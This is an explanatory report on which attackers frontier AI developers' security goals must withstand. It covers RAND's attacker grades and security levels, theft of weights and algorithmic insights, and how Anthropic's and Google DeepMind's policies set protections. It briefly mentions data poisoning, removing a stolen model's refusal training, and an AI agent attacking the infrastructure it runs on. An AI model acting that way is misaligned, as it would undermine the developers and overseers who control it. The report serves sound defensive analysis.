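# Security goals for frontier AI developers: which attackers must their defences withstand?

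## What is a security goal, and what does it protect?

A security goal states which attackers a company undertakes to withstand. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and can help with dangerous work, which gives many kinds of people a reason to steal them or tamper with them. Security staff call any such person, group or government a threat actor. No company can hold off all of them, so a developer must choose which ones to defend against and record that choice in its security goal. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a goal, which should also cover insiders, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

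The goal concerns attacks on the developer and its model. It doesn't cover customers who ask a chatbot for help with a crime, because developers have separate defences for that.

### Model weights

The main asset that a security goal protects is the model's weights, which the EU Code calls "model parameters". These are the billions of numbers that the model learns in training, and together they represent what it knows (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The weights are stored in files like any other data, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer.

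The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights. It focused on weights because they condense everything expensive about a model. Its report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only the weights, computers, and the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or less than seven dollars per million words. These figures date from 2024, but the reason to steal a model is still that running one costs far less than making one.

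Theft is worse than misuse because a developer can limit and respond to misuse of a model it still controls. The model runs on the developer's machines and has been trained to refuse certain requests. Separate filters check what goes in and what comes out; Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such filters when it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025. The developer can also monitor accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that the company says it banned and reported accounts. A user may get past these safeguards for a while, but the developer can find out, close the account and fix the weakness for all users at once.

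Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the filters or account monitoring, which are part of the developer's service. The only safeguard in the copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and further training on harmful examples can remove it. Nobody monitors the thief's machines, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A hosting site can remove a file, but anyone who has already saved it keeps it. Bengio and colleagues expect a stolen closed model to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the precautions a responsible publisher would take. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a thief does not answer to courts, customers or the press as a legitimate company does.

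In distillation, a rival uses a model's interface to imitate some of its abilities without ever holding the weights. The rival asks the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because every question passes through the developer's own service, the developer has a chance to spot the pattern and block it.

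Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the Reuters journalist Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that few were known. RAND counted at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, pointing to a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The small number of known cases is probably not very reassuring, because copying leaves the original file in place, so a developer may never notice a theft, and a developer that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

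How much a thief gains from stealing a model also depends on which models anyone can already download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. A stolen model is most useful during that lead, because once a comparable model is freely available, the stolen copy adds little to what the thief could already do. For this reason, RAND left out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure.

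### Other assets, and the difference between theft and sabotage

RAND focused on weights and set aside several other assets, though it acknowledged that they matter. A developer writing a security goal has to decide whether the goal covers those assets too.

A security goal can protect research know-how. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its employees and board in April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The article adds that the hacker probably did not reach training data or algorithms, but a competitor can still learn from such conversations which ideas work. Know-how is also harder to protect than weights.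 RAND observes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and that far more people need to know it than need access to the weights, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and have to be sent over a network or carried out on a physical device.

A security goal can also protect the integrity of the training data and code. An attacker may change how the finished model behaves by slipping chosen material into the training data, a technique known as data poisoning. Someone who can alter the code might build in a hidden means of control.

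A security goal can also cover control of the running model. An intruder on the developer's servers could use the model with its filters off, change its instructions or shut it down, all without copying anything. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, adds that the intruder could be an AI agent attacking the infrastructure it runs on.

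These cases are either theft or sabotage. In a theft, someone copies an asset and the original goes on working as before, so the harm comes from what is done with the copy. Sabotage alters or disrupts the original, which harms everyone who relies on it, starting with the developer. Defences against the two overlap only partly. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protective measures, lists encryption and access controls for weights alongside version monitoring, which helps reveal changes to them. A cap on outgoing traffic makes removing terabytes of weights slow and conspicuous, but it doesn't stop a saboteur who only needs to get a few lines of code in. A developer with good evidence that it can prevent theft may therefore have no evidence that it can prevent sabotage, and a goal that refers only to "attacks" doesn't make clear which of the two the developer meant.

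### Goal, mitigations, assurance and remaining risk

No event could disprove a developer's claim that it takes security seriously. The developer could repeat the claim the day after someone stole its model weights.

Suppose instead that the developer announces that it can withstand criminal groups but not targeted state operations. It can test this claim by hiring skilled attackers, giving them the tools, money and time that a criminal group would have, and seeing whether they can steal the model's weights. A successful theft would show that the claim is false, while a failed attempt would be evidence for it but not proof. If a foreign intelligence service later steals the weights, the developer has not broken its word, because it had warned customers and governments that its defences might not stop such an attack.

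Anthropic published a goal of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The May 2025 version, since replaced, set a standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company undertook to withstand politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, internal employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets. The standard did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. A footnote also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, so the protection against employees was narrower than the main list suggested.

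The list of attackers is the goal. It answers the question "against whom?", and three other things often get mixed up with it.

Mitigations are the means of meeting a security goal. Anthropic's policy called for encryption, physical security, tight control over who can reach the weights, traps for intruders, and a security staff of roughly 5–10% of all employees. A list like this is not a goal, because nobody can judge whether a measure is enough until the developer names the attacker. Disk encryption, for instance, stops a burglar who steals the disk but not an employee who holds the key.

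Assurance is the evidence that the measures do what the goal requires. The same policy included plans for independent checks of the company's threat analysis, audits of a sample of its controls, and regular simulated attacks by outside experts. A developer can have an admirable goal and expensive mitigations but hardly any assurance, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell this from real protection.

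The remaining risk has two sources. Attackers whom the developer declared out of scope may come anyway, and attackers in scope may get through because a measure failed or the evidence for it was poor. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility when it put the standard into effect in May 2025, writing that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A loss to an out-of-scope attacker still matters to the developer. If a state steals a company's weights, the company has a security incident to deal with even if its goal excluded states.

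Even a goal as detailed as Anthropic's leaves some things unspecified. "Highly protected" has no numerical threshold, so if one in twenty attempted break-ins succeeded, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the company had met its standard. The goal also focused on the theft of weights, so it set no comparable standard for sabotage.

### Why some attackers stay out of scope

The strongest attackers may be impossible to stop. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible at the time, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. Customers want the model online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

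Security also costs money and slows research. RAND's advice includes reducing the number of people who can access the weights and, for the highest protection, moving training and research onto completely isolated networks. Researchers run fewer experiments when they have to ask permission to open files and cannot reach the internet from the machines that hold them. Competing developers notice this slowdown immediately, while the benefit of preventing a theft is harder to see.

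Companies cannot buy some of what they are missing. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments hold, and that securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Gekker and colleagues argue that the threat from states exceeds what any single company can address alone, and they recommend public money for measures that firms cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that their advice could enlarge its market. If much of the damage from a theft would fall on people outside the company, a developer that weighs only its own losses will leave too many attackers out of scope.

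A developer may also exclude an attacker because the attacker would gain little. Anthropic gave this reason in 2025, saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. This reasoning is sound, but it counts only some of the harm. Alper reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to five AI companies in the autumn of 2026 that China's theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in AI. Whether or not he is right about the lead, a state can benefit from a model even if its weapons scientists learn nothing from it, and it can pass the copy on to someone who would learn a great deal. A goal is much easier to judge when the developer says whether it excludes attackers because it cannot stop them or because they would gain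 too little to matter.

### Three classes of attacker

Non-state outsiders are people and groups with no authorised access to the developer's systems and no government backing. They range from amateurs to organised criminal gangs and rival firms' spies. Their skills vary widely, so RAND also grades attackers by what they can do.

Insiders are people whose work gives them access that outsiders lack. Policies differ on whether contractors and cloud providers' staff count as insiders. An insider may act alone or for somebody else. A state-compromised insider is one whom a government has recruited, coerced or planted.

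State attackers are governments' intelligence and military services and the hackers who work for them. Developers usually need to distinguish broad campaigns that target any poorly defended company from operations planned against one developer, because a defence that stops the first may do little against the second.

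## How are attackers graded by what they can do?

To decide how strong its defences must be, a developer needs to grade attackers by what they can do, as well as sort them into outsiders, insiders and states. A hobbyist and a professional gang are both non-state outsiders, but the gang may have a thousand times the money. Most later security goals use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which has five grades of attack, OC1 to OC5 (operational capacity), and five matching levels of defence, SL1 to SL5 (security level).

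AI companies had by then begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but they had no common way to measure how strong security was. General cybersecurity frameworks, meanwhile, increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this was reasonable when a company mostly risks its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm everyone else.

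### Building the scale

The main evidence came from RAND's interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff knew how frontier developers work, but they had a stake in what would count as adequate security.

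RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from these interviews and a review of published work. An attack vector is one method that brings a thief closer to the weights, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's equipment. A real theft would usually combine several. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work. It also included a few advanced methods because several experts testified to undisclosed attacks. Outsiders can't check that testimony.

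The list covers only theft of the weights. It omits data poisoning, for example, because a thief is unlikely to need it. So a developer that uses these grades still has no scale for sabotage.

### The five grades of attack

RAND defines each grade by comparison with an imagined team. An operation falls within OC3, for example, if it is no more capable than ten experienced professionals working for several months. The table gives each definition's figures. "Infrastructure" here means the servers, tools and other groundwork an attacker has before the operation starts.

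| Grade | Title | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
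| OC3 (outsiders) | Cybercrime syndicates | 10 experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
| OC3 (insiders) | Insider threats | No figure; much less expertise than the outsiders | No figure | No figure; far fewer resources than the outsiders | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
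| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

The grades describe operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those nations care about most. A promise to defend against states is therefore unclear, because the same state can attack at several grades.

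The titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence. The grades are thresholds on a continuum, so many real operations will fall between two grades. The grades are unevenly spaced, with the maximum budget rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5.

These budgets probably understate what states can do, because they cover only the specific operation. A state can reuse tools it has already paid for, and RAND points out that each further attack then costs much less than it would for an attacker starting from nothing.

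### One attack vector from OC1 to OC5

RAND rated how likely each grade of operation would be to succeed with each attack vector. The ratings run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), and each covers a band of 20 percentage points.

One vector is finding and exploiting individual zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet. The five grades of attacker are rated 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for this vector.

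Market prices help to explain these numbers. RAND reports that a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. Even the cheapest would cost ten times an amateur's budget, and few amateurs could find one by themselves in several days. A lone professional at OC2, who could just about buy the cheapest or might discover one in several weeks, gets a rating of 2. A criminal group at OC3 has up to $1 million and ten experienced people, which raises the chance to 60–80%. At OC4 and OC5 the chance is above 80%.

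This vector doesn't distinguish the two highest grades, and it makes OC3 look almost as dangerous as OC4. Another vector, direct access to zero-days at scale, separates the three grades more clearly, with OC3 scoring 2, OC4 scoring 4 and OC5 scoring 5. A government can collect many unknown flaws at once, for instance by requiring researchers to report them to the state. RAND explains that an attacker with fifty zero-days is a different kind of problem from one with two, because the first can break the monitoring software and then the backup defences.

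| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw in software that the target has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
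| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic defences, roughly those of SL1, plus any particular defence that the vector is about beating. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. The 4 for OC3 therefore means that a criminal group has a 60–80% chance of completing one useful step against a poorly protected company, not of stealing a well-protected model.

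The ratings determined much of the contents of the security levels. RAND puts the measures against an attack vector into the level that matches the lowest grade of attacker for which the vector scores above 1. Getting a candidate hired scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 at OC4, so by this rule the measures specific to planted employees belong at SL4. RAND counts eight vectors that become feasible only at OC4 or OC5, although its table appears to show nine. The cut-off is crude, because a rating of 1 can still mean an almost one in five chance of success.

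The estimates are also least reliable for the most capable attackers, since the experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND settled on a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. RAND gives several reasons to think the ratings are too low. One is that many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only known attacks will underestimate what states can do. That seems plausible, but readers cannot verify it.

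### The five security levels

Each security level corresponds to the attacker grade with the same number. RAND defines each level by the attackers it is meant to withstand, and provides a benchmark listing the controls a system at that level should have. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the controls of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Definition: which attackers? | Benchmark: examples of controls |
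|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, fairly frequent software updates, basic security training |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Restricted software for all work with the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
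| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a ban on devices near the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Has a plausible claim to stop most of the operations that the most capable states care about most (OC5) | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

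Stronger attackers call for more layers of defence because they are rated as having more zero-days. Two layers may be enough against a gang that can break only one of them, but an attacker who has dozens of zero-days might get through both in an afternoon.

"Can likely thwart" is a weaker claim than it may sound. RAND gives no percentage for "likely", just as Anthropic gave none for "highly protected". The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover only "most" operations of the matching grade. If a defence stopped 95% of OC4 attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would more likely than not fail at least once in 14 attempts, and a single success is enough to lose the weights permanently. The top states spread their hundred or more yearly operations over many targets, but a frontier developer is an attractive target.

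The definition of SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would work. Developers could not meet even that standard in 2024, and RAND expected them to need help from the national security community to do so.

The word "likely" also hides much disagreement. The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about the basics at the highest levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The claim that a given list of controls will stop a given attacker is therefore fairly well supported at the lowest levels, but closer to an educated guess at SL4 and SL5.

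### Insiders and criminal gangs in the same grade

OC3 includes both a team of ten professional hackers who start with no access and an employee, perhaps a senior researcher, who has little money and may know nothing about hacking but already works with the model.

RAND put them together because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. It acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. Reducing the number of people with access to the weights helps against both, since a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop gains whatever access that employee had. But watching for signs of a disgruntled employee does little against an outside gang. RAND therefore included in the SL3 benchmark every measure needed against either attacker.

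This works well enough for a developer that adopts the whole benchmark, but it describes developers' actual security poorly. No level fits a company with excellent defences against criminal gangs but no means of stopping its own staff. The company doesn't strictly meet SL3, but SL2 understates its defences. SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

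Because different kinds of attacker share the OC3 grade, the OC3 rating for each attack vector is that of whichever attacker would be best at it. The 4 for zero-days, for example, presumably reflects professional hackers and not an angry employee. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker who is stronger than any single one, though a gang that recruits an insider could match it.

### What a single scale leaves out

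RAND knowingly simplified when it combined an attacker's funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access into a single scale, because companies and policymakers needed ordered levels. It advised readers to adjust the scale to the threats they expect.

The definitions don't include motive, so the scale ranks attackers by how hard they are to stop, not by how likely they are to attack. A friendly government may be capable of an OC5 operation but have no wish to steal the model, while a much weaker gang may try every week. Motive also affects how attackers behave, since a spy wants the theft to stay secret, but someone who plans to publish the weights only has to stay hidden until they have copied them.

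The grades differ most clearly in the size of the attacker's budget, but physical access can replace money. RAND notes that cleaners and maintenance workers may be able to reach a machine without breaking in, and it describes a case in which attackers posed as overnight janitors to install recording devices on a bank's computers. A supplier's technician may have similar opportunities.

The scale doesn't measure patience separately either. Time rises with headcount and money, from days for one amateur to years for a thousand specialists, so one person willing to wait three years for a good opportunity doesn't fit any row. Waiting is particularly cheap for an employee, who earns a salary in the meantime.

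A state can also use legal power instead of hackers. OC4 and OC5 include "legal cover", but that phrase gives little idea of what a government can do to a developer's suppliers. In China, for example, the law requires researchers to disclose zero-days to the state before they tell the company whose product has the flaw, according to RAND. A government that can order a cloud provider or chip maker to cooperate may not need to break in.

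This matters most when the state is the developer's own. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to copy the weights in secret. It warned that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. Two companies with identical defences could therefore face quite different risks from an OC4 operation, depending on where they are based and which countries' laws bind their suppliers.

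### Know-how and the insight security levels

The 2024 scale was for model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker grades and examines what it would take to protect algorithmic insights from each. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to train a model or select its training data.

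These insights are very valuable to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights can run that one model immediately. Using a stolen training method requires the computers, data and engineers to train a model, but a thief who has them can use the method in every later model. A small criminal group might therefore gain more from weights, and a well-funded rival developer more from insights.

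The study drew on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 from the earlier framework, some with substantial changes, and added six:

- approaching former employees;
- drawing information out of current employees in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- hiding recording devices inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen;
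- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Most of these would be useless for stealing weights directly, because the files are too large.

Know-how is harder to protect than model weights. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short, and participants in the workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, log every access and limit how much data leaves, but it can't do the same with an idea that exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it.

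Employees who leave still know secrets such as training methods after the company closes their accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. The same is true of current staff at a conference, where researchers are used to discussing their work openly and a friendly stranger can ask good questions. These people have no bad intent, so a programme that looks for disloyal employees will probably miss them.

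The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including risks from former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These attacks succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so an amateur can sometimes manage them, and developers have to worry about amateurs too. The ratings need some caution. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore show how many experts thought an attack was feasible rather than how likely it is to succeed.

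The study proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that few people know more than one part.

| Level | How the developer divides its secrets |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special divisions; mostly the same basic controls as for weights |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
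| ISL3 | Formal compartments, with lists of who may enter and monitoring of what passes between them |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments, so that a planted employee could reach only one |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and all work on the protected insights takes place at approved secure sites |

The higher levels would be very hard on researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. ISL4 adds strict rules on international travel and a duty to report relationships, and ISL5 adds on-site living quarters. The experts disagreed on whether all of this is worthwhile. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, justified their cost, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states.

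Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't claim that every insight needs such protection, and they take no position on which ideas companies should publish. They also allow a developer to choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. To distinguish weight ratings from insight ratings, they rename the 2024 levels WSL1 through WSL5, for "weight security level". A developer that says only "level 4" may therefore be protecting its insights at a much lower level.

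### A level as a goal and as a checklist

Each of the 2024 levels has a definition, which sets a goal, and a benchmark, which is a checklist of controls. "SL3" can therefore mean either that the system can likely thwart criminal gangs and insiders or that the developer has installed the controls in the benchmark.

A developer can complete the checklist for a security level without being able to stop the attackers it is meant for, or the reverse. Suppose a company installs every control on the SL3 list for its main system, but a research team has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. An ordinary criminal group could still steal the model. RAND gives almost the same example to explain why heavy spending on defences against one kind of attack can't make up for a gap elsewhere. Another company might skip several listed controls because its systems work differently, and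 still be able to stop an OC3 attack.

RAND tried to prevent the confusion. It describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need correction over time. The controls are its estimate of the minimum a system needs to meet the goal, not a guarantee that it will. RAND also marked several attack vectors, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access), as likely to change very rapidly. If attackers improve, a company that completed the 2024 checklist may no longer meet the goal.

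Suppose a company announces that it is "at SL3", and a disgruntled employee then steals the weights. If the company meant that it meets the goal of likely stopping such attackers, the theft is evidence against its claim, although one failure can't disprove "likely". If it meant that it has completed the checklist of security measures, the claim can still be true, and the fault may lie with the list. Customers and regulators who took the claim as a promise about attackers would then learn that it only described the measures in place. "We are working towards SL3" is even less clear, because it leaves open whether the company can stop anyone today.

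The two meanings also call for different evidence. An auditor can check a list by looking at settings, records and locked doors. Checking whether the goal is met requires simulated attacks at OC3 strength, which take longer and produce results that are easier to dispute. A company that wants a quick certificate therefore has a reason to prefer the checklist.

A company that says which meaning it intends also has to say what the level applies to. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's own use, the public service, and copies on another organisation's machines. A developer could protect the public service to SL3 while its researchers work with the same weights under SL2 controls. A thief would go after the research copy, so the model as a whole would be protected only to SL2.

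## How does a developer decide which attackers a model must withstand?

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the harm a thief could do with a stolen model. The developer works out which dangerous things the model can do and who would become more dangerous by having it, then sets its security to keep those people out. Uplift is the field's word for how much a model adds to what someone could do without it. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen gives a lot of uplift to a malicious student, but hardly any to a government laboratory that has grown it for decades.

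Anthropic describes its original policy of September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company would bring in stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the weights. Most of the difficulty lies in working out from a model's capabilities which attackers those safeguards must withstand.

### From a dangerous capability to a list of attackers

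The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Testers then check whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2024) required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, and therefore to test versions without the usual refusal training. They also had to account for the extra tools, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

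Next, the developer asks which attackers would gain from using the model. The same 2024 policy called for threat models that combine an actor, a route to harm, the ability the actor lacks, and the type of harm. For cyberattacks, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends writing out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. The model helps an actor a lot if it can do a step where the actor is stuck, but little if the actor could already complete every step or is stuck on something no model can supply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from a research organisation that tests AI systems, leaves out nuclear weapons because the hard part is getting nuclear material.

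Some of those who would gain from stealing the model may not be capable of it, so the developer also asks which of them could plausibly succeed. It then picks a level of security that should stop those attackers.

Which attackers a model must withstand depends on what the developer compares the model with. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A model can be dangerous by either baseline, but its theft wouldn't make things worse if the thief could download something just as good. Google DeepMind therefore allows weaker security for a model that can do nothing meaningfully different from less protected models already available to the public.

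### A model that helps novices make a biological weapon

Anthropic's 2024 policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Individuals and small groups who have the motive but lack the knowledge gain most from such models, because state weapons programmes have their own specialists. The policy therefore called for protection against theft by non-state attackers and left out states that target the company. Anthropic was concerned that many more people would be able to cause this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as well.

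Google DeepMind thinks the people likely to gain the most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to carry out a theft at RAND's OC3, the level of a criminal syndicate. It recommends "security level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. METR's template specifies SL3 at a similar threshold.

These two answers are closer than they look, despite their different numbers, because the extra measures in 2+ address much the same attackers as SL3. But this makes Google DeepMind's stated reason slightly odd, since uplift alone doesn't justify measures against well-resourced outsiders if the people who gain it can't carry out an OC3 theft. The company also argues that some of these weapons are so hard to defend against that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging, whoever caused it, and that reason does justify the measures.

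Developers have also had trouble telling whether a model has crossed this threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model needed the stronger standard but could not rule it out, so it adopted security against non-state thieves as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is a cautious way to apply an if-then rule, but a developer may then choose which attackers to defend against based on a capability that nobody has demonstrated.

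### A model that speeds up a state's own programme

States have more to gain from stealing a model that is useful to specialists. In March 2025, according to its version history, Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The developer of such a model can no longer exclude states on the ground that they would gain too little, and states are far better at stealing models than students are.

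Anthropic's 2026 policy describes a similar danger without mentioning states. In its example, a team has millions of dollars and several members with recent PhDs. To design a new biological or chemical weapon, the team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. If a model can take the specialist's place, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, so an effective international agreement could shorten the list of attackers a model must withstand.

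A model that automates AI research raises the stakes again, because whoever steals it can use it to build better models. Google DeepMind distinguishes two stages:

- **A model has substantially accelerated AI progress.** The company recommends SL3. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into working systems, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.
- **A model can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.** The company recommends SL4, because a thief with enough computing power might soon reach capabilities far beyond those of the stolen model.

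Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for this kind of model, and its recommendation explicitly covers thieves backed by top-tier states. That looks too low, because SL4 is meant to stop leading states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones. A government that thought a model could shift the balance of power would be unlikely to treat stealing it as a standard operation. Anthropic may have chosen SL4 because developers could not yet reach SL5 in 2024.

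Neither company promises to reach even SL4 on its own. Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must take it on, and Anthropic says it can't commit to it unilaterally. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 rewrite made SL4 an "industry-wide recommendation", although Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. A developer can use the uplift argument to arrive at a list of attackers and still leave them out of its security goal.

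### Theft without weapons uplift

A state with no use for a model in its weapons programme could still steal it to help its own AI companies catch up, or to study it for weaknesses before attacking the businesses that rely on it. When developers apply the uplift argument, they count only catastrophic harm, so these gains don't affect which attackers they decide the model must withstand.

One answer is proportionality. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also calls for "proportional" governance. For its cyber threshold, for example, Google DeepMind recommends only level 2+, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. Its reasons are that defenders can automate too, society can adapt, and higher security would slow innovation.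 It adds that it may protect a model more strongly than the framework requires because of other security considerations. A developer can therefore guard against industrial espionage for business reasons, but outsiders can't tell from the published goal whether it does.

Another reply is that a stolen model loses its value once open-weight models catch up. This is persuasive when the thief wants a cheap chatbot, but much less so when the thief wants the developer's lead over its competitors, or stays hidden in the developer's network and steals the next model too. The argument is weakest for a model that automates AI research, since a few months' use could be enough to produce its successor.

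### Stolen copies that improve or spread

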